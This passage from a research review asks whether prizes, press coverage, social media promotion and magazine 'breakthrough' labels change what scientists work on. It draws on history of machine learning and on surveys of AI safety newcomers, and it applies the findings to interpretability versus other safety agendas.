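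Neighbours and comparison papers followed almost the same citation trend until the appointment. Afterwards, the neighbours drew about 7% fewer citations a year than if they had followed the comparison papers' trend, and they never recovered. With other ways of choosing the comparison papers, the loss ranged from 6% to 8%. It was greatest for recent papers and disappeared for those that were already seven years old. Papers by the winner's previous collaborators didn't lose citations, but papers by people who only collaborated with the winner later still did. This suggests that readers were responding to connections they knew about.

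The lost attention did not simply go to the winner. In a companion study of the same honour, *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) found that citations to the winners' own earlier papers rose only slightly and briefly. Reschke and colleagues suspect that scientists also deferred to the winner. If a laboratory appears to own a problem, others may choose one slightly further off, where they can still claim credit. In support of this, citations to neighbours fell by about 21% from within their own small field, compared with 5% from outside it. The papers that still cited the neighbours were also a little further from them in subject than before. However, the institute also funds its investigators' research, so rivals may have been avoiding a well-funded competitor rather than deferring to a title.

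Less prominent fields showed the opposite pattern. When Reschke and colleagues divided fields by the standing of the journals they published in, neighbours in the upper half lost about 17% of their citations a year, while those in the lower half gained about 12%. The gains were concentrated in the bottom 20 to 30% of fields. The team argues that outsiders doubt whether an obscure field is worthwhile, so an honour for one member reassures them about everyone in it, whereas in a well-regarded field nobody needs that reassurance and the prize mainly settles who matters most. Azoulay and colleagues likewise found that prizes boosted winners' papers more when the papers' quality was uncertain.

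### Can both results be right?

The two studies measure different things. Jin and colleagues counted all papers and people on a fairly broad topic, including new ones. Reschke and colleagues tracked citations to a fixed set of old papers in a much smaller area, where a typical neighbour had about 126 related papers.

After a prize, older papers that resemble the winner's can receive fewer citations even as their topic grows. Suppose scientists publish 100 papers a year on a topic, each citing 10 of these older papers, for 1,000 citations in all. After the prize they publish 124 papers a year, a 24% increase, which is the average in Jin's data. If each new paper cites only 7.5 of the older ones, because it cites the winner or addresses a slightly different problem, the older papers receive 930 citations, 7% fewer than before.

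The studies disagree about whether a prize attracts people. Reschke and colleagues think fewer scientists enter the winner's immediate area, while Jin and colleagues found more entrants to the topic. Jin's team counted entrants, which is more direct evidence than the citations from which Reschke's team inferred the change. Both could be right if newcomers join the broader topic but avoid the winner's immediate area. However, the studies are hard to compare because Jin's covers hundreds of prizes across science and Reschke's covers a single honour in one country's biomedical research. A firmer answer would need both measures for the same prizes.

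The broad count is the relevant measure of how many people choose one safety agenda over another, such as interpretability over control. Reschke's result concerns the mix of work within an agenda. The companies that Heaven credited are roughly in the position of winners, so Heaven's entry might draw a student to interpretability who still avoids the methods those companies favour.

### Prizes that did not follow fashion

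Researchers can avoid the selection problem by studying prizes whose organisers had little freedom to favour popular topics. The Royal Agricultural Society of England ran annual competitions for new farming technology, and for some of them it set the prize categories by strict rotation, regardless of what was fashionable. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied these awards from 1839 to 1939 in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*. They found that prizes greatly increased the number of competitors and also affected the quality of patents filed at the time, especially where the rotation applied.

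This makes it harder to argue that recognition always follows growth. But the Society announced its prizes in advance, as organisers of AI alignment contests have done, so inventors could work towards them. People apply a breakthrough label after the work is done, without promising anything to the next person who enters the field. Entering a competition is also a much smaller commitment than changing fields, since an inventor can exhibit a machine that already exists.

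### Newspaper coverage during a strike

A magazine's list is closer to a newspaper story than to a prize, and journalists are selective too. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* shows that newspapers covered 13.1% of initial studies of a biomedical association but only 2.4% of follow-up studies. If papers covered by journalists go on to receive more citations, it may be because they were first or more striking.

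The sociologist David Phillips used a 1978 strike at the New York Times to separate the effect of press coverage from the newspaper's choice of which articles to cover. According to his university (UCSD, 1991), he and his colleagues first compared 1979 New England Journal of Medicine articles that the Times had covered with articles of the same type, in the same issue, that it had not. The covered articles received 73% more scientific citations in the first year and remained ahead in each of the ten years after publication.

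During the strike, from August to November 1978, the Times staff prepared a reduced edition for the record, but nobody could buy it. Journalists still chose medical articles to cover. If covered articles were cited more only because journalists picked important research, the articles chosen during the strike should also have been cited more than others. They were not, and Phillips concluded that publicity itself had brought the extra citations. He suggested that the journal's regular readers might see a finding twice, and that other researchers might turn to an article only after reading about it in the Times.

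The design is ingenious, but the study is too small to support a general rule. A weekly journal publishes only about a dozen issues in three months, and the Times covered only some of their articles. With so few articles, failing to find an advantage during the strike is not strong evidence that there was none. *How open science helps researchers succeed* also describes the study as small and calls the evidence for a citation advantage from news coverage tentative, though a correlational study from 2003 also suggested one.

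Others have found the design hard to repeat. *How do the media report cancer research?* looks at research covered by the BBC, where there was no strike to exploit. It compares the citations of covered papers with the average for their journals, which cannot show how often those papers would have been cited without the coverage. The Times also had an influence in 1979 that few outlets have now. Other newsrooms followed its choice of stories, and doctors had no search engines or social media feeds for finding papers.

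### Randomly chosen papers on social media

Researchers can settle the selection problem more cleanly by choosing at random which papers to publicise. Publicity and citations often go together, but press officers and scientists tend to publicise their best papers, so the correlation cannot show that publicity raises citations. In *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research*, which covers 273 studies, papers with a press release had about two-thirds more citations for their age than papers without one. *The Use of Twitter by Medical Journals* lists six studies that found a positive relationship between mentions on Twitter (now X) and citations, and two that found none.

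*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most careful trials. Eleven scientists, who had about 15,000 followers on average, each covered one journal in their field. Once a month, a coordinator picked five new papers at random from each journal and asked the scientist to post about one of them in their usual style. After ten rounds, the scientists had promoted 110 papers, leaving 440 unpromoted for comparison. Their followers did not know about the experiment.

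In the five journals that supplied figures, promoted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the others on the day of the post and 2.6 times as many the day after. Three years later, other people had posted about them roughly twice as often. But they had only 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, and neither difference was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues calculated that detecting gains of that size would take between 330 and 770 promoted papers. Their trial is therefore much stronger evidence against a jump like the one Phillips reported than against a gain of 10%.

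*Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) used a longer follow-up, because citations often peak four or five years after publication. A neurosurgery journal randomly chose half of 177 papers and promoted each with a single social media post. After four and a half years, the promoted papers had slightly fewer citations than the others, with a plausible range for the effect from 43% fewer to 5% more. The following table compares both trials with four earlier ones that Branch and colleagues describe.

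| Source of papers | Papers in the trial | Promotion | Effect on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public health journal | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | None detected after two years |
| European cardiology journals | 694 | Twitter post, with free access for a day | 12% more, but disputed |
| Heart and chest surgery journals | Four promoted a day | Posts shared by 13 accounts | Increase of 3.1 against 0.7 after one year, but disputed |
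| A headache journal | 48 | Press releases, graphics, news outlets and several social media sites | 11% to 19% more after two years, depending on the database |
| Eleven life-science journals (Branch and colleagues) | 550 | One post by a well-followed scientist | 7% to 12% more after three years, not significant |
| A neurosurgery journal (Schmidt and colleagues) | 177 | One post by the journal | None detected after four and a half years |

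The disputes weaken the case for an effect. In the cardiology trial, the promoted papers were free to read for 24 hours, which alone may have brought citations. A critic also showed that the difference was no longer significant after allowing for how widely citation counts vary. Schmidt and colleagues add that the journals had picked papers they considered relevant to cardiologists. An outside reanalysis of the surgery trial found no benefit, though the trial's researchers stand by their result.

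Of the six, the headache trial most closely resembles real press coverage, because it promoted each paper through many channels at once. It found gains of 17% in one database and 19% in another, both barely significant, and a gain of 11% in a third, which was not significant. The trial promoted only 24 papers, so these figures could easily be too high or too low.

A single post is also very weak publicity. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, the first report on the neurosurgery trial, found that the posts did not increase visits to the papers or downloads of them, so they could not have led to more citations. In Branch's trial, the average post led to 18 clicks. These null results on citations are therefore little guide to the effect of a magazine feature that people discuss for weeks.

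The trials show that people can notice, download and share a paper without using it in their own work. Branch's promoted papers attracted far more attention for years, with little or no change in citations. A surge in web searches for "mechanistic interpretability" or in visits to an explainer would therefore be poor evidence that anyone had changed their research. None of the press or social media studies looked at whether readers changed topic, which is a much bigger step than adding a reference.

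### From prizes and newspapers to a magazine's list

Nobody appears to have measured whether research on a technology grows faster after a magazine lists it as a breakthrough. The published reviews of MIT Technology Review's past choices examine whether the technologies succeeded. Duarte and Zhang (2025), in *techno-optimism and the flop*, reviewed the magazine's lists since 2001 and found many failures. The 2015 list, for example, included Project Loon, a plan to bring internet access to remote areas, which Google shut down in 2021. Duarte and Zhang urged the editors to study their mistakes and asked whether media hype had swayed them. MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops* announces an editorial by Duarte in the magazine about why some of the listed breakthroughs failed. Neither piece shows what effect the label had, since a technology that failed may still have attracted many researchers, and one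 that succeeded may not have needed the label.

Economists and management scholars have studied news magazines' awards to chief executives. *The Paradox of Awards* reports that winners of the American awards received larger pay rises at first and smaller ones later, partly because the media and analysts then expected more of them. Whether a research topic suffers a similar disappointment is an open question.

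Evidence on prizes has to substitute for the missing studies of breakthrough labels, and some of it fits the 2026 label well. In Jin's data, prizes were followed by the most growth when the winner's work was recent, and the editors draw their picks from the past year's reporting. The items are also narrow enough for someone to start working on them. MIT Technology Review's *Other People’s Breakthrough Technologies* (2013) contrasts the magazine's specific technologies with the consultancy McKinsey's list, which included broad trends such as the mobile internet. But like the prizes followed by less growth, the label carries no money and covers every field of technology rather than a single discipline.

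The effect of recognition also depends on who gives it. Most scientific prizes carry the authority of other scientists, and a researcher in AI control has little reason to defer to journalists about which safety agenda is most promising. But Reschke and colleagues speculate that status should have larger effects when the audience knows less than the people it is judging. That fits a philanthropist reading a technology magazine better than a biologist reading a journal.

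Their finding about obscure fields is harder to apply to interpretability. An agenda that few outsiders take seriously would gain the most from a breakthrough label, and by January 2026 more outsiders had come to take interpretability seriously. A label for debate or theoretical work, which had far less published research and public attention, might have done more for everyone in the area.

AI safety is also far smaller than the disciplines in Jin's study. Those disciplines have thousands of topics, so a prize draws people from many of them and no single topic loses much. AI safety has half a dozen agendas drawing on the same applicants, so a similar pull toward one could noticeably shrink another. This would also distort any attempt to copy Jin's method, because the agendas available as matches for interpretability are the ones most likely to have lost people to it.

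The prize studies give a rough idea of how large an effect to look for, and how soon. In Jin's data, the gap in new entrants reached 37% after ten years. If it widened at a steady rate, it was about 3% after the first year. An effect of that size would bring three more applicants to a fellowship stream that had 100, while chance alone typically changes such a count by about ten. Students may react faster than the scientists in Jin's data, who counted as entrants only once they had published. Even so, a label with as strong an effect as an average scientific prize could fail to produce a visible change in applications in 2026.

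## Earlier fashions in machine learning

The January 2026 label is too recent for any slow effects to show, but the same magazine has listed AI topics since at least 2008. Its editors picked deep learning in 2013, reinforcement learning in 2017 and generative adversarial networks in 2018, and researchers have had years to respond. Two older episodes involved far more money than a magazine could influence. Neural networks fell out of favour around 1970, and a boom in "expert systems" collapsed in the late 1980s.

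### Three labels and what followed

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so that later layers can build complex features out of simpler ones. MIT Technology Review's *The 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2013* (2013), published that April, described it as an attempt to rethink a longstanding problem. Microsoft (2013) had already reported in a January slide deck that its researchers had cut the speech recognition error rate from about 23% to under 15%, after more than ten years without improvement. The New York Times had covered the method in November 2012, and in March 2013 Google bought a start-up that Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two students.

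*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that 94% of the AI papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work before journals review it, had appeared after 2012. Comparing the years before and after the 2013 label would make it look very effective even if it had little effect, because research on image recognition and language, where deep learning had its early successes, was growing rapidly, and students and companies could see those successes for themselves. If the label added a few per cent to growth on this scale, the effect would be undetectable.

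Reinforcement learning trains a computer by trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes. It appeared first on the list of breakthrough technologies that MIT Technology Review (2017) released that February. A year earlier, a program that used it had reached world-class strength at the board game Go, years before most people expected (MIT Technology Review, *Playtime’s Over*, 2017). The editors named DeepMind, Mobileye, OpenAI, Google and Uber as the key players, according to Fierce Sensors' *MIT’s Annual Technology Review Reveals 10 Breakthrough Technologies For 2017*. Most of these companies were already investing heavily in AI. Klinger and colleagues found that companies published disproportionately on deep reinforcement learning, so corporate budgets are a plausible reason for the topic's growth.

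The 2017 entry listed the technology's availability as "1 to 2 years". One of its best-known uses came later, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human ratings to train ChatGPT, released in 2022. Jin and colleagues followed prizewinning topics for ten years. A ten-year follow-up of this label would count the rush into chatbots as growth after the label, although the editors had nothing to do with it. A shorter follow-up would avoid that mistake but could miss gradual effects.

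Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are pairs of neural networks trained against each other. For example, one network produces fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones, so both improve. Ian Goodfellow and a few colleagues published the first study in 2014. Newcomers could already find the topic without the 2018 label. By then, according to MIT Technology Review, researchers had written hundreds of papers on the method, and one enthusiast kept a web page called the "GAN zoo" to track its many versions.

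Growth started before the label in all three cases and continued afterwards, as one would expect if editors choose topics that are already growing. Without matched topics for comparison, these figures cannot rule out a modest effect of the label.

### How diffusion models displaced GANs

GANs also show that a method labelled a breakthrough can lose its place within a few years. Condliffe (2018), in *Top Breakthrough Technologies For 2018*, wrote that GANs sometimes produced bicycles with two sets of handlebars, but that some experts thought GANs were beginning to grasp the structure of the world they saw. They were also hard to train. If the network that spots fakes is too easy to fool, training does not improve the images that the other network produces.

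Diffusion models are trained to remove noise that a computer has added to real images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, without a second network as an opponent. Researchers published the idea in 2015, three years before the magazine's list, but few others took it up until about 2020. In 2021, OpenAI researchers showed that diffusion models could beat the best GANs on a standard test of image quality. The image generators that became popular in 2022, such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, used diffusion.

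The GAN label did not stop researchers from switching to diffusion, and nothing suggests that it delayed them. Switching was easy in image generation because researchers could compare both methods' scores on the same pictures and reuse most of their data, chips and programming skills. A few people had also kept working on diffusion while GANs were fashionable, which is the temporary diversity that Zollman recommended.

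AI safety has the second feature to some extent but mostly lacks the first. No test shows whether a year's work on interpretability reduced the risk from AI more than a year's work on control. If a label draws too many people to one agenda, they may take longer to find out than the GAN researchers did. But slow feedback also makes it hard to prove that too many people are working on that agenda.

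### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

The best-known story about reputation in AI concerns the perceptron, an early neural network. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Rosenblatt (1958) announced that a machine would soon be able to recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". According to The Open University, the New York Times reported after a Navy press release that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

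The usual account is that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that such networks were severely limited, and that funders and researchers then abandoned them. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) gives a more complicated account, based partly on interviews with the researchers and funders involved.

The central proofs concerned perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights. Take one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and otherwise outputs 0. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1:

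1. With both inputs at 0, the sum is 0 and the output should be 0, so t must be at least 0.
2. With only one input at 1, the output should be 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t.
3. With both inputs at 1, the sum w₁ + w₂ is then greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t. The output is 1 when it should be 0.

No choice of weights avoids this. A network with an extra middle layer can do the task, but at the time nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that larger networks would also disappoint. In a 1970 review, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that the book did not deal with what enthusiasts considered a typical perceptron, and that the potential of more complex ones was mostly unexplored. Most researchers nevertheless took the proofs to apply to neural networks in general.

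Perceptron research began losing funding before the book came out. A perceptron group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funds for its machine in 1966 and moved to robotics. Rosenblatt also failed to get the large sums he wanted, and Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, was sure this happened "well before" the book. Denicoff told Olazaran that ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

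Growth in American science funding also slowed from about 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted practical results, which Rosenblatt was not promising. His machines stored their weights as continuous electrical quantities, while digital computers, which suited symbolic AI, were improving fast. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's ONR grant, thought a larger perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

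However, the criticism in the book could have influenced funders years before it was published. Minsky and Papert decided to write the book around 1963, and Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. Papert later acknowledged that they wrote it partly to stop money and effort going to work they saw as misleading.

Press coverage of Rosenblatt's work had given symbolic researchers something to react against. Yovits welcomed the coverage because agencies need public support to keep funding research. But Rosenblatt complained about headlines such as one about a Frankenstein monster designed by the Navy, and symbolic researchers mocked him as "a press agent's dream". Charles Rosen of the Stanford group thought Minsky resented the attention Rosenblatt was getting in a field Minsky had left. Press coverage of one agenda can therefore provoke its rivals into attacking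 it, an effect that the models of credit and copying leave out. Symbolic AI also received exaggerated publicity. A 1970 Life magazine article on a robot called Shakey was full of claims that the scientists disowned, though Olazaran thinks it probably helped the project's funding.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, concludes that the proofs were taken as a verdict on neural networks because symbolic AI was gaining institutions, money and authority. His evidence on the order of events is valuable, but his method favours this conclusion. In his earlier thesis, he adopts the view that a side's technical superiority results from winning a scientific dispute and so cannot be the cause. Starting from that rule, a researcher cannot conclude that the technical problems were decisive. Yet the lack of a good training method gave funders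 a sound reason to hesitate, regardless of anyone's reputation.

The shift did not shrink AI as a whole. Membership of the main American interest group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. The new members joined a field that mostly taught symbolic methods. The major textbooks of the late 1970s and early 1980s covered those methods, and one of them, published in 1983, dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. A student who relied on those books would not have known there was a choice of approach. Some researchers, mostly in Europe and Japan, kept neural networks going in the 1970s, often within psychology and neuroscience.

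### The revival of the 1980s

Interest in neural networks returned when researchers found they could train networks with several layers using back-propagation, which works backwards from errors in the output to adjust the weights in every layer. McCain (2005), in *Explorations in Bibliometric Historiography*, says the field became visible again around 1984. Olazaran reports that Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT estimated there were about 200 neural network researchers before the surge and 1,200 after it, with the fastest growth between 1986 and 1988. In their survey of 700 researchers, 75% had entered the field since 1984. Only 18% came from computer science, compared with 34% from electrical engineering and 19% from the physical sciences.

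The dates suggest that people arrived before the largest new sum of public money:

- 1985: About 60 people attend a neural network meeting in Santa Barbara.
- April 1986: A meeting in Utah draws 160, and the organisers turn others away for lack of space.
- June 1987: The first large international conference draws 1,500.
- October 1987: ARPA, by now renamed DARPA, begins a study of neural networks.
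- 1988: The second international conference draws 2,200, and DARPA's study team proposes spending $390 million over eight years.
- 1989: DARPA begins a 28-month programme worth $33 million.

DARPA thus provided about $14 million a year, less than a third of the yearly rate its study team had proposed. Meanwhile, some courses on neural networks were turning graduate students away, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. The prizewinning topics in Jin's study similarly attracted more researchers without receiving more money from the US National Institutes of Health. The DARPA manager behind the neural network study even called the technology more important than the atom bomb. But a working training method preceded the surge of interest, so publicity probably amplified the revival rather than starting it.

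The revival also shows how widely skills can transfer. Most of the newcomers to neural networks were engineers and scientists from other disciplines, and few came from symbolic AI.

### Expert systems and the fear of Japan

While neural networks were out of favour, symbolic AI had its own boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this infection". Engineers interviewed experts, wrote down their rules, and corrected the rules when the program made mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led much of this work, argued that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

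Real results supported the enthusiasm for expert systems. XCON, which started with 480 rules, turned customers' orders at the computer manufacturer DEC into detailed plans for assembling the machines. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Nearly every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems mentioned XCON.

Japan's government then gave the field a much larger endorsement when it launched the Fifth Generation Project in October 1981. The ten-year, $850 million programme included work on natural language and knowledge-based systems. Feigenbaum, who had a commercial interest as co-founder of three companies in the field, led a campaign to present the project as a major economic threat. He warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. American, British and European authorities responded with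 their own programmes, though none had independent evidence that the Japanese approach would work. They reacted to Japan's choice much as later people in a cascade react to earlier ones, though they also had an ordinary reason to insure against falling behind.

People followed the money quickly. One veteran recalled that a new expert systems company seemed to appear every week. By 1984, anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find a well-paid job. At a conference panel that year, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that the programmes might fail, the companies might close, and researchers might hurriedly rename their projects to avoid mentioning AI.

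DARPA based its programme on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Its speech recognition work went well, but most other parts disappointed, and in 1987 the agency dropped its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle. Companies found that programs meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems. According to Communications of the ACM, a shortage of AI specialists had also driven up wages, which made it harder for other firms to afford such teams. The rush into the field therefore made its products more expensive to run.

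Relational databases store information in linked tables. Like expert systems, they began as a bold idea of doubtful practicality, went through impressive prototypes, in their case at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Companies such as Oracle turned them into standard business software. Both technologies attracted early enthusiasm, but customers could use databases without employing scarce specialists to rewrite them, whereas expert systems needed constant attention.

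The Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, did not revive expert systems. Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy, who had worked on speech recognition, received it in 1994, after the expert systems industry had collapsed, and mentions of expert systems in English-language books fell steeply during the 1990s. In Jin's data, fields grew more after a prize when the winning work was recent, so this late award fits the pattern, though a single case is weak evidence.

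McDermott's joke about renaming projects points to a difficulty in measuring the effect of a breakthrough label. When AI meant symbolic methods, researchers who had continued with neural networks worked under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". If a breakthrough label makes "mechanistic interpretability" fashionable, some researchers will attach the term to work they were already doing, so the number of proposals that mention it could rise even if nobody changed what they studied.

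### Did AI research become narrower?

A famous topic can grow without narrowing a field, as long as other topics grow too. To test this for AI as a whole, Klinger and colleagues picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million arXiv papers posted up to August 2020. They used software to group words that tended to appear in the same abstracts into 750 topics, then removed 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret.

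They measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics. The Weitzman measure depends on how different the topics are, whatever their size. The Rao-Stirling measure combines both by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adding up the results.

For example, suppose a field has two topics, one of them a safety agenda, with a distance of 0.8 between them. If each has half the papers, the Rao-Stirling score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If the safety agenda shrinks to 20% of the papers, the score falls to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.13. The Weitzman score stays the same, because both topics still exist.

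AI research became much more diverse after 2012 and then stopped diversifying from 2017, as measured by balance and Rao-Stirling diversity. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off in most versions. The team got broadly similar results when it repeated the analysis with a different way of finding AI papers, a different topic model, and equal numbers of papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline. The evidence is therefore stronger for stagnation than for narrowing, and diversity grew for several years after the deep learning label.

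Methods may still have become less diverse, because the topics include subjects such as health, robots and online shopping as well as techniques. If researchers apply one technique to many new subjects, the field can look more diverse while its range of techniques shrinks. In the same data, the shares of symbolic methods and of statistical techniques outside deep learning both fell.

Companies researched a narrower range of topics than other institutions. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company involvement, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations, 188 of which the team studied between 2018 and 2020, allowing for how much each published. All twelve estimates based on balance or the Rao-Stirling measure suggested that companies were narrower, but only three were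 clearly distinguishable from chance. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft. A student who chooses a leading university for its prestige may therefore find a range of topics similar to that at a large company.

Individual organisations also tended to work on a slightly wider range of topics over time, although the field as a whole did not. This can happen when organisations add the same topics. For example, if three safety laboratories each work on one agenda and then all add interpretability, each laboratory becomes broader while the field becomes more concentrated.

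The data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so they cannot show how large language models affected the mix of research. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that designing chips for transformers, the networks behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as diffusion models for text. The paper bases this warning on incentives and does not offer a new measurement of diversity.

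### Hardware as a rival explanation

The warning about transformers applies an idea from *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ideas that lose can look like failures when they are only ahead of the available computers and software. Hooker argues that the problem is growing because specialised chips make it more expensive to try ideas they were not designed for.

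Deep learning is the standard example. Researchers had most of its key concepts by the 1980s but could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when they had large datasets and graphics chips originally developed for video games. The editors of *MIT Technology Review* recognised this. Their summary of the 2013 entry, reproduced in Hines (2013), *MIT Technology Review’s 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2013*, began with "massive amounts of computational power". In the introduction to the 2018 list, *「ブレークスルー・テクノロジー10」2018年版発表にあたって*, the magazine's editor, Lichfield (2018), attributed most of AI's sudden success to the explosion of data and to new chips.

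If so, cheaper computing produced both the results that impressed the editors and the growth that came after the label. The same explanation fits part of the perceptron story, since digital computers suited symbolic AI and Rosenblatt's analogue machines were a dead end. It fits expert systems less well. Companies sold computers designed for the systems' programming language, but the systems failed because their rules were expensive to maintain.

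Hardware and reputation are hard to separate because each can lead to the other. After deep learning succeeded on graphics chips, investors paid for more chips and data, which made it more successful. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware by writing algorithms for machines that do not exist yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. A label that attracts investors could therefore help an idea get the hardware it needs to succeed, even if the label had no direct effect on researchers.

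Comparisons between methods that use the same hardware are more informative. GANs and diffusion models both run on graphics chips, so the invention of those chips cannot explain why diffusion models replaced GANs, although cheaper computing made diffusion's many small steps more affordable. Safety agendas also share most of their hardware. For them, the equivalent of a lottery win might be the release of a powerful model that anyone can download, which lets outsiders examine its internal computations. If interpretability grew after such a release, a researcher who looked only at the date of the magazine's list would mistake the effect of better access to models for an effect of the label.

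### The picks that did not become famous

Of the earlier labels, people remember deep learning, reinforcement learning and GANs because those topics became famous. Lichfield's list of ten AI picks from 2008 to 2018 also includes "modeling surprise" (a form of machine learning, 2008), chips modelled on the brain (2014), robots that teach each other (2016) and self-driving trucks (2017).

Choosing cases by their fame can make labels seem to cause growth when they don't. Suppose that three in ten promising AI topics take off whether or not a magazine lists them. The editors list ten, and three take off. Someone who later studies only those three will find rapid growth after every label. The brain-like chips help correct for this bias because they received the same recognition a year after deep learning, but companies went on to train their largest models on graphics chips and other conventional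 processors.

The two longer histories have the opposite bias. Historians return to neural networks and expert systems because their reversals were dramatic, and seldom write about topics that drew moderate attention and grew at a moderate rate, so these cases cannot show how often fashion distorts a field. The Fifth Generation Project does show that a large endorsement can bring money and workers into an approach before anyone knows whether it will work. But that took rival governments with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend, and even DARPA's endorsement of neural networks came after most of the people had already entered the field.

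## What newcomers say drew them in, and the role of popular explainers

The dates of the neural network revival show when people arrived, but not why each of them came. Organisations that recruit people into AI safety have asked newcomers directly. Most asked how people had found the field, and hardly any asked why they had chosen interpretability over control.

What introduces people to AI safety can differ from what leads them to choose a research agenda. Suppose a student hears about AI risk from a friend, signs up for a course, and picks interpretability because that week's exercises were the most fun. A survey that asks only how people first heard about AI risk will record the friend but not the reason the student chose interpretability.

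### How people find the field

Many AI safety researchers came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. The research group Rethink Priorities regularly surveys the movement's members. The survey is open to anyone, so it has no meaningful response rate. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports roughly 1,850 respondents for one analysis of the 2024 survey.

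80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that now concentrates on advanced AI, reported in a review of its own work that 59% of respondents named it as important for getting involved, when they could give several answers (80,000 Hours, 2025). In the same review, 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, and only personal connections ranked higher. Excluding TED talks, only 2% of men and 0.4% of women first heard of effective altruism (EA) from a video.

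The EA Survey also covers people who work on malaria or farm animals. In 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a survey more relevant to AI safety. It invited people its staff and advisers considered promising in "longtermist" work, which aims to protect the long-run future and includes AI safety. It asked them in several ways what had been important in their path to that work. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that no question had more than 217 responses.

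BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, asks applicants where they heard about the course. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, analysed the replies for one round. MATS and ARENA, a five-week London course in the programming skills used in safety research, have also surveyed their participants, but asked what they had gained or enjoyed.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Main answers |
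|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2024 | Roughly 1,850 people | Where they first heard of EA | Personal contact 18%; 80,000 Hours 16%; book, article or blog post 13% |
| Rose, 2020 | Up to 217 people, by invitation | What most increased their expected impact | Organisations 40%; specific people 30%; books and other content 15%; groups and forums 10% |
| Jones, 2024 | Accepted applicants, on the application form | Where they heard about the course | A recommendation 60%; web search 8% |
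| MATS, 2025 | 123 former fellows who chose to reply | How MATS had helped them | Research skill 32 people; stronger CV 30; connections 24; mentor's reference 21 |
| ARENA, 2026 | All 26 who finished | Favourite part of the course | Interpretability 9; reinforcement learning 8; basics of neural networks 5; projects and careers 3; evaluations 1 |

Recommendations matter more than publicity in these figures, but Jones's category is broad. Of the 60%, 15 points came from 80,000 Hours, including its website. Another 5 points came from five sources combined. The two that make videos are Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade, and the animation channel Rational Animations. Together they brought in at most 5% of accepted applicants.

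BlueDot accepted only 15% of applicants who came from the channel Rational Animations, compared with 58% of those from 80,000 Hours. But 45% of those accepted from the channel missed no more than one session, the highest rate for any source and above the 30% average. An explainer with a mass audience may attract some good applicants even if most are unsuitable. The numbers are small, though, and Jones suspects that the course favoured applicants who already shared its way of thinking about AI safety.

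The answers suggested that impact was spread much more evenly across recruitment efforts than Rose had thought it might be. Rose had thought that a handful of efforts might have had more than 100 times the impact of the rest. Still, the written work of some individuals, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had an impact comparable to that of whole organisations. Most of the influences date from 2015 to 2018, before the best-known explainers of interpretability existed.

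### What people leave out when they explain themselves

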